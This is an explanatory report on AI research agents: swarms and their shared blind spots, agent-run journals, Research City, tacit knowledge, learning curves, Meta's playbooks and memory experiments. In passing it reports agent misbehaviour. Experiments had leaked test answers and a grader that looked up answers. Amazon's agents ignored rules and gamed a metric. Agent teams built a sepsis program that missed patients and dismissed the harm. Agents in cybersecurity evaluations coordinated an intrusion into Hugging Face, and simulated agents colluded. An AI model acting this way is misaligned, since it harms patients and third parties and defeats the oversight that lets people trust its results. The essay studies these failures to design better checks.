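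The agents' checks were far more reliable when they used the code. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its reviewers, which read only the text, objected to 11 of 16 drafts that contained a known flaw. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which openly described the limitation. The journal's agent editor said such reviewers "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", and their objections are therefore of little use for deciding which papers to trust.

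During a pause in the reviews, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that checked the answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own paper, and it found that test answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

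An agent also turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the original data. These tests overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. Text reviews can therefore suggest checks, but someone still has to run them to find out whether a conclusion holds.

Agents sometimes misinterpreted their results even when the numbers were correct. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as if they showed a "collapse" of self-improvement.

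### Little new and little accumulated

Two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers against matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agent papers scored 2.01 points higher for rigour and only 0.39 lower for novelty, although novelty made the headline of Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026). Their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. These ratings deserve little weight, because the two models read only the text. In a separate check, all 21 text-only judging set-ups failed a simple test that used papers with scrambled words.

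The gap was much wider in *continual learning*, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing what it has already learned. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies in this field with 166 human papers from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agent studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers proposed a solution and beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agent studies. In most of their studies, the agents identified a problem in a test they had built themselves and did not solve it.

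This comparison favors the human papers, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and the agent studies were not selected this way. A sample of all human work on continual learning, including rejected papers, would probably have shown a smaller gap. But selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 90% and 20%, especially since the agents stopped at diagnosis even when they studied the same question as a human paper.

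Groups of agents can produce new results when their answers can be checked exactly. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes agents from several model families that chose their own directions without a leader. They found new results on five mathematical problems and proved theorems that explain how some of their constructions work.

The society's citations are better evidence of whether agents build on each other's work. A *citation chain* runs from one paper to a paper it cites, then to one that the second paper cites, and so on. If each result makes the next one possible, chains should become longer than chance would produce. The agents' chains were no longer than a random baseline predicted. Twelve weeks is a short time, many of the laboratories joined only in the last stage, and a citation is an imperfect sign that one study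 depends on another. But agents can finish a study in days, so longer chains had time to appear if the community was steadily building on its findings.

Athanor's agents did build on each other. All four agents had contributed training to 28 of the 32 models they scored after hour 84. A likely reason for the difference is that they inherited working models whose scores they could trust. Building on a paper takes research judgement, because an agent has to decide whether the claim is true, whether it applies to a new problem and what question it raises.

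Sharing scores can also reduce exploration. In controlled trials within the society study, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader. This differs from the problem in Athanor, where the agents chose the same data before they had any scores to share. Hiding scores for a while could reduce crowding but would not change choices that come from the agents' common training.

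### Why sixteen copies are not sixteen researchers

An example with invented numbers shows how these limits combine. Suppose a company sets 16 copies of one model to work on a problem, and a single copy with its own GPU has a 10% chance of finding the next improvement in a day. If the copies searched independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 81%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the improvement lies in the model's blind spot, so that no copy will ever find it. Otherwise each copy has a one-in-six chance of finding it, which keeps the overall chance for a single copy at 10%. The copies also fall into four groups of four, and every copy in a group runs the same search. The company has only four GPUs and gives one each to four copies chosen at random.

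| Limits on the group | Calculation | Chance of success in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.9¹⁶ | 81% |
| Shared blind spot | 0.6 × (1 − (5/6)¹⁶) | 57% |
| Shared blind spot and duplicated ideas | 0.6 × (1 − (5/6)⁴) | 31% |
| The same, with only four GPUs | Average over all ways to choose four copies | 25% |

The group of 16 is therefore only two and a half times as likely to succeed as one agent. Adding 12 GPUs would raise the group's chance only from 25% to 31%, because the extra copies would repeat existing searches. Replacing the copies with 16 independent agents, but keeping four GPUs, would raise it only to 34%. Doing both would raise it to 81%.

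The same limits reduce the benefit of sharing successes. If four agents working on the ten-stage problem always split into two pairs, with each pair running one search, they would finish 6% of the time instead of 52%.

How much real agents duplicate one another's ideas depends on the model. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates. More recently, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that models without a reasoning stage proposed a narrow set of similar ideas, while reasoning models explored more widely. None of the models spontaneously proposed that an effect did not exist, which human scientists do more freely, and running more copies would not correct this.

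### When a problem is nobody's job

A group can also overlook problems that a single agent would have dealt with. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445.

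Srinivasan and colleagues compared how a single agent and a team resolved this conflict. In the team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points with two less capable models. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a single agent's behaviour is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

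The teams' programs saved money by missing patients, a trade-off that a single agent was much less willing to accept. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole. When they noticed harmful results, they were more likely to ignore them, explain them away or treat them as someone else's concern. Keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, but here it left no agent responsible for the patients' safety.

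Several obvious remedies did not reliably work, including having coders review each other's parts, even with instructions to consider safety, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with the two strongest models. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification, and one coder, acting as safety lead, had to check the finished program and could change any part of it.

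In a swarm of research agents, every agent could easily run its own experiment properly while none checks the data or the test that all of them use. A lead responsible for those checks would not need to decide what the others investigate, so an otherwise leaderless team could have one too.

### Institutions for agents

Asaria and colleagues want to build such roles into a community's rules. They argue that a large population of agents will organise itself in any case. Their example is from July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations turned a shared software store into a message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face. The agents soon had coordinators and a division of labour that nobody at OpenAI had planned.

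In their alternative, agents compete for computing power much as scientists compete for grants:

- A person, called the mayor, announces a topic, a budget and a deadline.
- Agents called principal investigators each submit a proposal or explain why the work is not worth doing.
- Three judges score every proposal separately, one for its method, one for its value and one for its boldness.
- The best proposals receive computing power, and each winner directs a group of around a hundred agents.

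Other rules address the weaknesses of swarms. Some investigators prefer risky ideas that others have avoided, and some specialise in trying to refute published results. These sceptics compete for the same money as other investigators and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check. Investigators present their findings at occasional conferences, so that different approaches have time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead.

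Asaria and colleagues prefer rules enforced by software to written instructions. They cite simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion among agents from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban had no reliable effect. Amazon's experience also supports enforcement, since its agents kept repeating an experiment that their instructions ruled out.

The first results from their own community, Research City, are promising but unsettled. It has about ten thousand agents, of which only a few hundred are principal investigators. Its human mayor asked the agents to improve how language models are pretrained, and several laboratories chose to study whether a model trains faster when it is grown from a smaller one. One laboratory reported that this method reached the same quality with about 30% less computing power, even counting what was used to train the small model. Other laboratories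 tested the claim and did not all agree. The mayor wrote each new call for research after reading the laboratories' papers, and so still had a large part in choosing the questions.

Proposals that take little effort to write are already a problem, since one small call attracted close to a hundred. MoltJournal, which Torres (2026) describes in *No. 036*, might help by requiring agents to write reviews that an editor finds adequate before they can publish. The journal also draws reviewers from different model families where it can, which should help with shared blind spots. In a protein-design project that Torres also covers, a separate reviewing agent caught some errors but missed others because it shared the other agents' assumptions.

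People cannot easily take over the checking. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave swarms of ordinary coding agents little more than a topic and an instruction not to stop. Within weeks the swarms had produced drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated that a full review would take them months.

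Nobody has yet shown that a community like Research City does better than a leader with workers or a plain swarm given the same computing power. Asaria and colleagues designed Research City so that all three could receive the same calls and budget, but they have not run the comparison. In the closest precedent they cite, a test with 16 agents, investigators with review panels and reputations produced more novel and higher-quality findings than independent agents on the same budget.

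## What a research team knows and how agents record it

A community of agents can have sensible rules for funding and review and still know little about the model it is trying to improve. An engineer who has spent two years on one model knows which jobs crash and which promising ideas have already failed. New colleagues learn this by asking, but an agent has to find it in a file. Some kinds of knowledge are much easier to write down than others.

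### Six kinds of institutional knowledge

The table divides a team's institutional knowledge into six kinds, with examples from Karpathy's nanochat and Amazon's book recommendations.

| What the team knows | Example | What a written note tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| How to run a job | A 26-layer nanochat model runs out of memory with 32 sequences per GPU | Very little, until the hardware or software changes |
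| What it tried, and under which conditions | Karpathy tried three other datasets, and each made his model worse | Conditions that nobody thought relevant |
| Why something failed | A bug at Amazon put the work of several GPUs onto one | The cause, if the log shows only the symptom |
| Which measures mislead | Amazon's agents raised their score by splitting books into ever smaller groups | How to spot the next misleading measure |
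| Which results transfer to larger models | Halving the batch helped in five-minute runs, but a 26-layer model needed a far larger one | A rule for cases that nobody has tried |
| What is worth asking | A contributor tried a fourth dataset after three had failed | Why the question looked promising |

A research team's knowledge includes operational knowledge, such as how to run a job, and research judgement, such as knowing which measures mislead, which results transfer and what to ask. A record of past attempts and why they failed helps with both, provided that someone can tell a broken run from a bad idea. If a bug ruins a run and the agent blames the idea, the record will wrongly list that idea as a dead end.

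Agents learn less about research judgement from failed runs because teams discover mistakes of judgement late, if at all. A team that is wrong about whether a result transfers to larger models finds out only when someone trains one. A team may also never learn that it chose a poor question, because nobody sees what it would have found by asking a different one.

### What people know but have not written down

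The chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea that scientists rely on *tacit knowledge*, which they can use but cannot fully state. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the example of cycling. A rider who starts to fall has to steer into the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The rule is correct, but nobody can learn to ride from it. Written instructions help only a reader who has the skill to apply them, so someone who has memorised a driving manual still has to practise driving.

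Training gives a language model many abilities that nobody wrote down as rules, such as recognising a typical memory error in a log, so it often needs only a short note. It mainly lacks knowledge of a particular company's models and tools.

How to choose a problem is harder to record in notes. Polanyi wrote in *Problem Solving* (1957) that recognising a problem that is solvable and worth solving is "a discovery in its own right". The investigator has to guess how hard the problem is, compare that with the team's abilities and judge whether the answer would be worth the labour and money. A research agent faces the same decision whenever an experiment will occupy several GPUs for a day.

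In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), the sociologist Harry Collins studies how tacit knowledge passes between laboratories. He follows physicists at Glasgow University who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's *quality factor*. The longer a material keeps vibrating after someone strikes it, the higher its quality factor. A group in Moscow had been reporting values of up to 400 million for about 20 years, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 50 million.

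The Glasgow group succeeded only after its members spent a week in Moscow and a Russian colleague twice came to work in their laboratory for a week. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread and used fine silk instead of steel piano wire. Sometimes he greased the thread by running it across his nose or behind his ear, and the group found that only some people's skin had suitable grease. He also spent days making tiny adjustments before he believed a low reading, whereas the Glasgow physicists would have accepted it after a morning.

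Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass between scientists in person:

- *Concealed*: the expert keeps a trick secret, or a journal has no room for it.
- *Mismatched salience*: the expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask.
- *Ostensive*: someone has to demonstrate it, as with the right amount of grease.
- *Unrecognised*: the expert does something important without noticing, and a visitor copies it.
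- *Uncognised*: people do it without knowing how, as when they form a grammatical sentence.

Software can help with some of these. A harness can log every command an agent runs. Comparing good and bad runs later may then reveal an important step that nobody had noticed, whereas in Glasgow someone had to be in the room to see such a step.

*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, by Collins, divides tacit knowledge into three broad kinds. *Relational* knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason, for instance because nobody thought to mention it. *Somatic* knowledge depends on the body, and *collective* knowledge depends on belonging to a community. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee". For example, machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still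 be acceptable. Researchers similarly share standards for how much evidence a claim needs.

The sapphire case also shows how a record of failures can mislead. The group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal that the Russian physicist had left in Glasgow after his first visit. The best result was about 20 million. The physicist then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as he had said. An agent keeping a list of dead ends might have recorded all 20 methods as failures, when the problem was the crystal.

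Collins recommends that scientists report how many attempts a result took. In his made-up example, a laboratory needed about 165 runs to get its first success and now needs about seven for each new sample. Attempt counts would also be useful in an agent's experiment record, because an agent that knows a method usually takes seven attempts has no reason to give up on it after three failures.

### How organisations learn and forget

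Economists have measured accumulated experience in factories by its effect on cost. The *learning curve* describes how the cost of a unit falls as a producer makes more of them:

c(n) = a·n^(−b)

Here c(n) is the cost of the nth unit, a is the cost of the first, and b determines how fast costs fall. Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). After T. P. Wright published figures for aircraft in 1936, engineers came to expect costs to fall 20% with each doubling, which means b is about 0.32. At that rate, if the first unit takes 10 hours of labour, the second takes 8, the fourth 6.4 and the eighth about 5.1.

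This curve never rises, but real costs sometimes do. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, examined the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The 112th took about a sixth as much labour as the first, but many later ones took considerably more. To explain this, Benkard uses a formula that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple introduced in 1990, in work on wartime shipbuilding:

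K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

K(t) is the organisation's stock of experience in month t, q(t−1) is the number of units it made the month before, and λ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. The cost of a unit now depends on K instead of n, so c(t) = a·K(t)^(−b). If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing and the formula reduces to the ordinary learning curve.

In an invented example, a research team has b = 0.32 and λ = 0.96. It starts with K = 1, when an experiment takes 10 hours of labour.

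| Situation | Experience (K) | Labour per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 10 hours |
| After a year at 10 experiments a month | 97 | 2.3 hours |
| After a further year with no experiments | 60 | 2.7 hours |
| After many years at 10 experiments a month, without a break | 250 | 1.7 hours |

The team loses 39% of its experience, K, during the idle year, but the labour per experiment rises by only 17% because it depends weakly on K. Even a team that runs experiments at a steady pace eventually stops improving, because K levels off at q ÷ (1 − λ), or 25 months' worth of experiments. At that level, the team forgets as much each month as it learns.

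The λ in this example is Benkard's estimate for Lockheed, where only 61% of the experience at the start of a year remained at the end. Costs there were more sensitive to experience, since doubling K cut labour by 35–40%. Benkard attributes much of the forgetting to staff turnover. Lockheed often could not rehire workers it had laid off, and under the union's seniority rules, filling one post could move as many as ten people into new jobs.

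Experience can also lose value when the product changes, even if nobody leaves or forgets anything. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage. Benkard's estimates imply that about 70% of the production tasks were common to both versions, so some of the experience gained on the original did not carry over.

Researchers disagree about how much organisations forget. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the wartime shipbuilding case using data from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier studies had, possibly none. The Minneapolis Fed describes economists' research on strikes at two aircraft makers, including Lockheed. Costs rose slightly around each strike and soon fell back, perhaps because managers who knew the work had kept production going.

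The strike evidence conflicts with Benkard less than it may seem to. At a λ of 0.96, a complete three-month stop would destroy about 12% of Lockheed's experience and raise labour per plane by only 8–9%. But the formula predicts a gradual recovery, so a quick one suggests that people who had stayed still had some of the knowledge.

For research agents, a file is the equivalent of a workforce that never leaves. Stored text does not fade, so its λ is effectively 1. But the model and software it describes keep changing, so a note that was correct when written can become wrong.

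### Meta's playbooks and scripts

Meta's *Auto-RecSys* (September 2026) provides the most detailed record of agents accumulating operational knowledge. Its agents work on recommendation models. An experiment typically takes three to seven days from idea to result, and an agent on any server can resume an unfinished one from shared storage.

Each model has a *playbook*, a written guide that agents update after each experiment. It covers:

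- the main code files and what they contain
- how to name new settings and where in the code to put them
- the exact command for checking a change, and what its output looks like when the check succeeds
- how to submit a training job, including the hardware, permissions, software versions and saved model to start from
- dead ends, each with its cause and fix
- procedures that have worked repeatedly

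A researcher typically learns all this over several weeks. At Meta, a person guides an agent through the first one or two experiments, and the agent drafts the playbook from what it has seen. When the team starts on another model, the agent reuses the playbook's structure, but a person has to help fill in the new contents.

A separate experiment record stores the outcome of every idea. An agent compares the new model with the baseline, labels the result positive, neutral or negative, and adds any lessons. Before proposing new ideas, agents search this record for repeats and for partial successes they could combine. They then rank the new ideas by likely gain, difficulty, risk and novelty.

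The system divides the work between written guidance and fixed scripts. The guidance is written in ordinary language and covers what to do at each stage and when to consult a person, and the agent decides how to apply it. The scripts handle operations that must be exact, such as saving an experiment's status or moving it to the next stage, and they reject invalid inputs. Agents are not allowed to edit status files freely, because a single wrong entry could corrupt the record of a whole experiment. Collins describes a similar step in laboratory science, when a difficult procedure becomes routine once someone builds it into a machine.

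Dead ends, however, are recorded as written guidance, mostly "DO NOT" instructions. Amazon's agents repeatedly ignored one such rule, while Meta's appear to have followed theirs. This may be because the rules covered different kinds of failure. Meta's dealt with problems like incompatible software versions, which cause the same error every time. Amazon's was about training length, and an agent can always argue that a length that failed before might work in a new context.

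Agents have already used the shared files to take over work from other agents. In one case, an agent finished changing a model's code and then crashed when its server's lease expired. A second agent, on a different server, found that the code was missing. It read the first agent's log, retrieved the change from Meta's code-review system and completed the experiment without human guidance.

### Repairs over 31 experiments

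Meta measured the value of the playbook by counting *major fix steps*, here called repairs, over 31 experiments on one model. A repair is a logged step that an agent spends recovering from an operational failure, such as a crashed job or a wrong hardware setting. The count excludes debugging an idea's own code, which depends more on the idea than on the playbook.

Repairs fell from 4.0 per experiment to 1.3 as the playbook filled up over the first 20 experiments. At the 21st, the team switched to a new baseline that compiled the model differently, had a new embedding module and other additions, and needed different hardware, permissions and software versions. The next five experiments all needed repairs, about as many per experiment as the earliest ones. Over the last six, the rate fell to 0.5 per experiment.

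The final figure amounts to three repairs, all in one experiment. The other five experiments ran from idea to analysis without repairs. The one failure came from a bug the agents had never encountered, so no playbook could have covered it.

The pattern of failures supports Meta's explanation that the playbook made the difference. A type of error typically appeared in one or two periods, was recorded in the playbook as a dead end, and then stopped occurring. For instance, after one generation of GPU caused three jobs to fail, the agents chose a more stable one. In a later experiment, an agent read that a fast method of computing attention did not work on certain hardware and used a slower substitute from the start.

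But there was no parallel control group of experiments that started from an empty playbook, so some of the improvement could have come from better infrastructure, easier ideas or changes to the agents' language model. The sequence is still better evidence than a campaign's final score would be, because the same kind of failure came back when conditions changed and went away again once the agents updated the playbook.

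### When old results stop applying

The decay formula only partly fits what happened at Meta. In the formula, costs rise as K falls, and the new baseline did make some of the agents' experience useless. But λ represents steady forgetting, and Meta's agents lost much of their advantage all at once. Lockheed's switch to a different version of its airliner is a closer comparison, because experience there lost value when the product changed.

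Even so, the sequence is hard to reproduce with a single stock of experience. With the 20% learning curve from the example, a return from 1.3 repairs to 4.0 would mean losing about 97% of K, and five more experiments could not then have brought the rate down to 0.5. It may be more realistic to treat the playbook as a list of separate hazards. Each hazard causes repairs until an agent records the remedy, and a new baseline adds several hazards at once. There are too few experiments to test either model properly.

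Some earlier research results also no longer held with the new baseline. Agents retried changes that had improved the old model, and six in a row failed. After the sixth, an agent concluded, unprompted, that the new baseline already captured the information these changes had added, so they were redundant or even harmful. It recorded the lesson, and the work shifted to ideas designed for the new baseline.

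This is one of the few reported cases of agents learning something like research judgement from their own record. It was expensive, since each of the six failures required a training run. The agent's explanation may also be incomplete, because some of the earlier successes could have been lucky runs, which would tend to give worse results when repeated on any baseline.

Outdated records of failures are harder to detect than outdated records of successes. If an agent retries an old success, the new result shows whether it still works. But an agent avoids an idea recorded as a failure, so nobody discovers that it would now succeed. Forgetting can even help, because a worker who has forgotten an obsolete rule will not follow it.

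The experiment record should therefore include the baseline with every result, and agents should treat results from older baselines as unconfirmed. Agents could keep avoiding operational dead ends until a related part of the software changes. The record could also list the most promising failed research ideas for retests that take little compute, especially when the new baseline removes the reason they failed.

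### The saving in human attention

Meta's agents save researchers' attention but not calendar time, because they do not make training faster. According to *Auto-RecSys*, an idea used to require hours or days of hands-on work, but now takes minutes if a person chooses the idea, reviews the code and leaves the rest to the agents. A person can now handle more than a dozen ideas with the attention one used to require.

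These are broad ranges, not timed comparisons of similar ideas, and Meta measured its own system. They also don't show how much the models improved.

The agents can also run without human approval, which takes less human attention but risks days of training on weak ideas. Meta prefers this mode only when the playbook is mature and the ideas are low-risk. In the longest such session, an agent made 970 consecutive log entries without human help as it diagnosed failed jobs, rebuilt software packages and resubmitted experiments.

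The system serves one researcher who manages several models. To share it, a team would need a common queue of ideas and a way to resolve conflicts between users, and Meta has built neither. The system's record carries over from one experiment to the next, but it does not yet count as standard infrastructure, because that would require most of a team to rely on it.

Nobody checks what the agents add to the playbooks, either. Real failures can still give the wrong impression of a method, as they did in Glasgow. This weakens Meta's argument that dead ends are correct by construction because they record failures that happened. Meta suggests checking new entries for conflicts with procedures that work, which would catch some errors. Repeating the failed run with only the suspected cause changed would be a stronger check.

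### Which knowledge still comes from people

The evidence that agents can accumulate knowledge is strongest for the task of running jobs. Meta's agents have improved their own tools. Some background agents that monitored training were stopping after three to five hours because each check added text until the context window was full. Another agent worked out the cause and replaced them with a scheduled task that starts afresh each time, so later agents did not need to remember the problem to avoid it.

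Agents can also keep a reliable record of what they have tried. AgentX-Model's shared record covered hundreds of experiments at Kuaishou, and Meta's record survives crashes and server changes. It is less certain that agents use such records well, as Amazon's repeated failures showed.

Agents are better at explaining a crash than a disappointing score. An error message narrows the search for the cause of a crash, and a successful rerun confirms the fix. At Meta, one experiment failed four times while the system was preparing the finished model for release. An agent switched to a procedure that skipped this step, and the next run succeeded. Someone else still had to fix the fault before the model could go through the normal release process.

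People still supply most of the knowledge about misleading measures. At both Amazon and Kuaishou, people, not agents, noticed that a better score was hiding a problem. Once someone identifies such a fault, agents can add a check for it and run that check every time. There is much less evidence that agents learn from one misleading measure to suspect others.

The same is true of knowing which results transfer to larger models. Meta hopes to screen ideas on small copies of its recommendation models, but it still has to establish whether the results carry over. Agents could collect the evidence by testing the same changes at several model sizes and recording which gains persist. A team could then use those records to reject many ideas before paying for a full-size run.

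Agents help decide what to ask. Meta's agents propose ideas from published papers and from gaps they notice in the model, and the six failures led one agent to change direction. But researchers also propose ideas, and a person usually chooses which ones to run. Nobody has yet shown that months of accumulated records help an agent choose better questions.

People may also find it harder to pass on their judgement as agents take over routine work. The Glasgow physicists, who had come to learn a measurement, learned patience by watching a colleague. Researchers at OpenAI now take fewer technical problems to one another. A playbook can preserve the solutions to those problems, but newcomers who no longer ask colleagues for help have fewer chances to see how experienced researchers think.

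## Experiments on how agents remember past work

Meta's count of repairs had no control group, but several other experiments compare how the same language model performs with different kinds of memory, or with none.

In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) changed one part of an agent's memory at a time and kept the rest of the harness the same. The agent had 100 attempts at each of ten data-science competitions from MLE-Bench, and 50 attempts to speed up each of 50 GPU programs from KernelBench. They tested the agent with each of three OpenAI models: the open model gpt-oss-120b, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol was the strongest on both benchmarks.

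After each attempt, the agent could write a *lesson*, a short piece of advice with a note on when to apply it. Before the next attempt, it picked the stored lessons that seemed relevant. It could then read at most 32,000 tokens, which had to hold the task description, any standing rules, the chosen lessons and the history of earlier attempts. In the baseline version, the history consisted of the latest attempts in full, and the oldest dropped out for good when space ran short. Tam and colleagues compared this with five alternatives:

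| Method | How it works | Average gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Folding | Every attempt gets a digest of two to four sentences, and the agent can reopen any attempt in full | 8.6% |
| Compaction | One running summary replaces the older attempts, while recent ones stay in full | 0.3% |
| Deletion | A lesson disappears after the agent has passed it over five times in a row | 4.1% |
| Merging | The harness combines a new lesson with an old one that closely resembles it | 2.2% |
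| Promotion | A lesson that contributed to an improvement can become a standing rule, which the agent sees before every attempt | 3.0% |

Folding came first in all six combinations of model and benchmark, which is hard to attribute to luck. Compaction did worse than the baseline in two. The order of the three methods for managing lessons is less certain. Deletion beat promotion in five combinations, but some margins were tiny, such as a competition score of 73.8 against 73.6.

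### Why digests beat a running summary

Suppose the task, rules and lessons take up 8,000 tokens, leaving 24,000 for the history. If a full record of one attempt, with its code and output, takes 3,000 tokens and a digest takes 100, the history has room for 8 full records or, with folding, 240 digests.

| Way of keeping 100 attempts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full records | 100 × 3,000 = 300,000 tokens | Only the last 8 attempts fit |
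| Digests | 100 × 100 = 10,000 tokens | All 100 fit, with room to reopen 4 in full |

A running summary would fit too, but it has less room for each attempt as the run goes on. A 3,000-token summary has room for an average of 300 tokens per attempt after ten attempts, but only 30 after a hundred. The agent can't recover details that have been dropped from the summary.

In the actual runs, the agent saw an average of 6.2 past attempts with the baseline and 42 with folding, although folding used a third fewer tokens. As one would expect, the agent set a new best score about equally often with folding, compaction and the baseline during the first tenth of the attempts, when there was little to forget. After that, it did so in 12.0% of attempts with folding, 10.2% with the baseline and 9.7% with compaction.

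Digests also eventually fill the available space. In the example, 24,000 tokens hold 240 digests, about a third of the number that Karpathy's 700 experiments would need.

Many current models can read far more than 32,000 tokens. When Tam and colleagues combined folding with deletion and gave GPT-6 Luna a 128,000-token window, the model won medals in 14 of 22 competitions instead of 13, and the share of GPU programs that it made more than twice as fast rose from 10% to 20%. They did not compare folding with the baseline at that size. Folding's advantage in short runs is probably smaller with the larger window, because the baseline drops nothing until the window is full.

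A compact history also saves money. Jabbarvaziri compared an agent that re-reads its whole history with one that stores it and reads a short summary with the last five results. The second agent used 90% fewer tokens over 15 rounds of tuning and 52% fewer over 40 rounds of code optimisation, where it still had to read the best code so far each time. Both agents did about equally well. But the code task started from deliberately inefficient code, and both agents' code levelled off at about 1.9 times the original speed, so a longer memory may not have helped much.

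### Why the strongest model used the fewest lessons

gpt-oss-120b picked between six and seven lessons per attempt, GPT-6 Luna picked one or two, and GPT-6 Sol picked about one every two attempts. Deletion, merging and promotion together improved gpt-oss-120b's results by an average of 5.1%, compared with about 2% for each of the other two models.

Sol may already have known most of what the lessons contained. The lessons were supposed to be general engineering principles, and a strong model's training data includes a lot about data-science competitions and GPU programming. If so, lessons about a company's private software could help it much more. Sol may also have overlooked lessons that would have helped, and Tam and colleagues did not test the effect of making it read more of them. In the competitions, Sol also had little room to improve, since its baseline score was 93.2 and a gold medal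 corresponds to 100.

Strong models may still need memory despite this finding. Folding, which preserves results instead of general advice, made Sol's GPU programs 8.3% faster. A model's training can cover which techniques often work, but not which ones failed on this program an hour ago.

### Whether lessons carry over to new tasks

The study's main limitation is that the harness emptied the lesson library before every task. The study therefore tests memory over 50 or 100 attempts at one problem, not over months of work on different problems.

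*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that stores each result with a lesson that gives the conditions under which it holds. If the stored lessons don't settle whether an idea deserves a full experiment, the agent runs a small pilot first. The system scored 13.1% higher than the strongest competing system and used 11.4% fewer tokens. The study has the same limitation, though, because the system's library of lessons started empty for each of the 25 research topics.

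In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether experience from one task transfers to the next. They gave five agents series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use in different places, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results throughout a series, while another started each task without them.

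Memory helped the agents start faster but rarely improved their final results. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with memory led by an average of 24 points out of 100. By the deadline, the best solutions they had found were only 1.2 points ahead. Much of the early lead arose because an agent scored zero until it had a working solution, and every model reached one sooner with memory. Kimi K3, for example, took 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7. When Qin and colleagues removed the benefit of an earlier and better first solution, no agent improved faster with memory than without it.

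Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose final results improved substantially with memory, by 7.6 points on average. The median gain was 1.3 points, so a few tasks account for most of the average gain. The other four models finished within a point of the same models without memory. Most comparisons were run only once, but three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar final results.

This pattern suggests that the agents mostly carried over operational knowledge. In one case, Sonnet recognised the structure of a task it had seen before, reused the code from that earlier forecasting task and adjusted it to the new data. Saving nine minutes matters little, but a failed first run on a production model can waste a day or more.

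Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. They gave fresh agents summary cards from related tasks, cards from unrelated tasks, or no cards. Sonnet's final score rose by 14.7 points with related cards and by 14.9 with unrelated ones. GPT-5.4 gained about five points from either kind. Perhaps the cards encouraged the agents to work more carefully. The test covered only four tasks, but it shows a weakness in studies that compare relevant memory only with no memory. Researchers using that design would have credited the whole gain to relevant experience.

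Memory helps agents more when their tasks are similar. *Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) tested more than ten kinds of memory on series of questions and simulated activities. With its best method, the gain from memory correlated with how similar the tasks in a series were, at 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.56 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On simulated household chores, that method cut the average number of steps from 22.6 to 11.5. These are old models and none of the tasks was machine-learning research, but a record of past research probably also helps most with problems like those that produced it.

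A team's memory also has to remain useful when the team changes language models, which may happen several times a year. In *SkillOpt*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied a keep-or-revert rule to the memory itself. One model edits a page of instructions for another, and the system keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate tasks. The final pages raised GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks by 23.5 points. A page about spreadsheets that the system developed in Codex raised an agent's score in Claude Code by 59.7 points.

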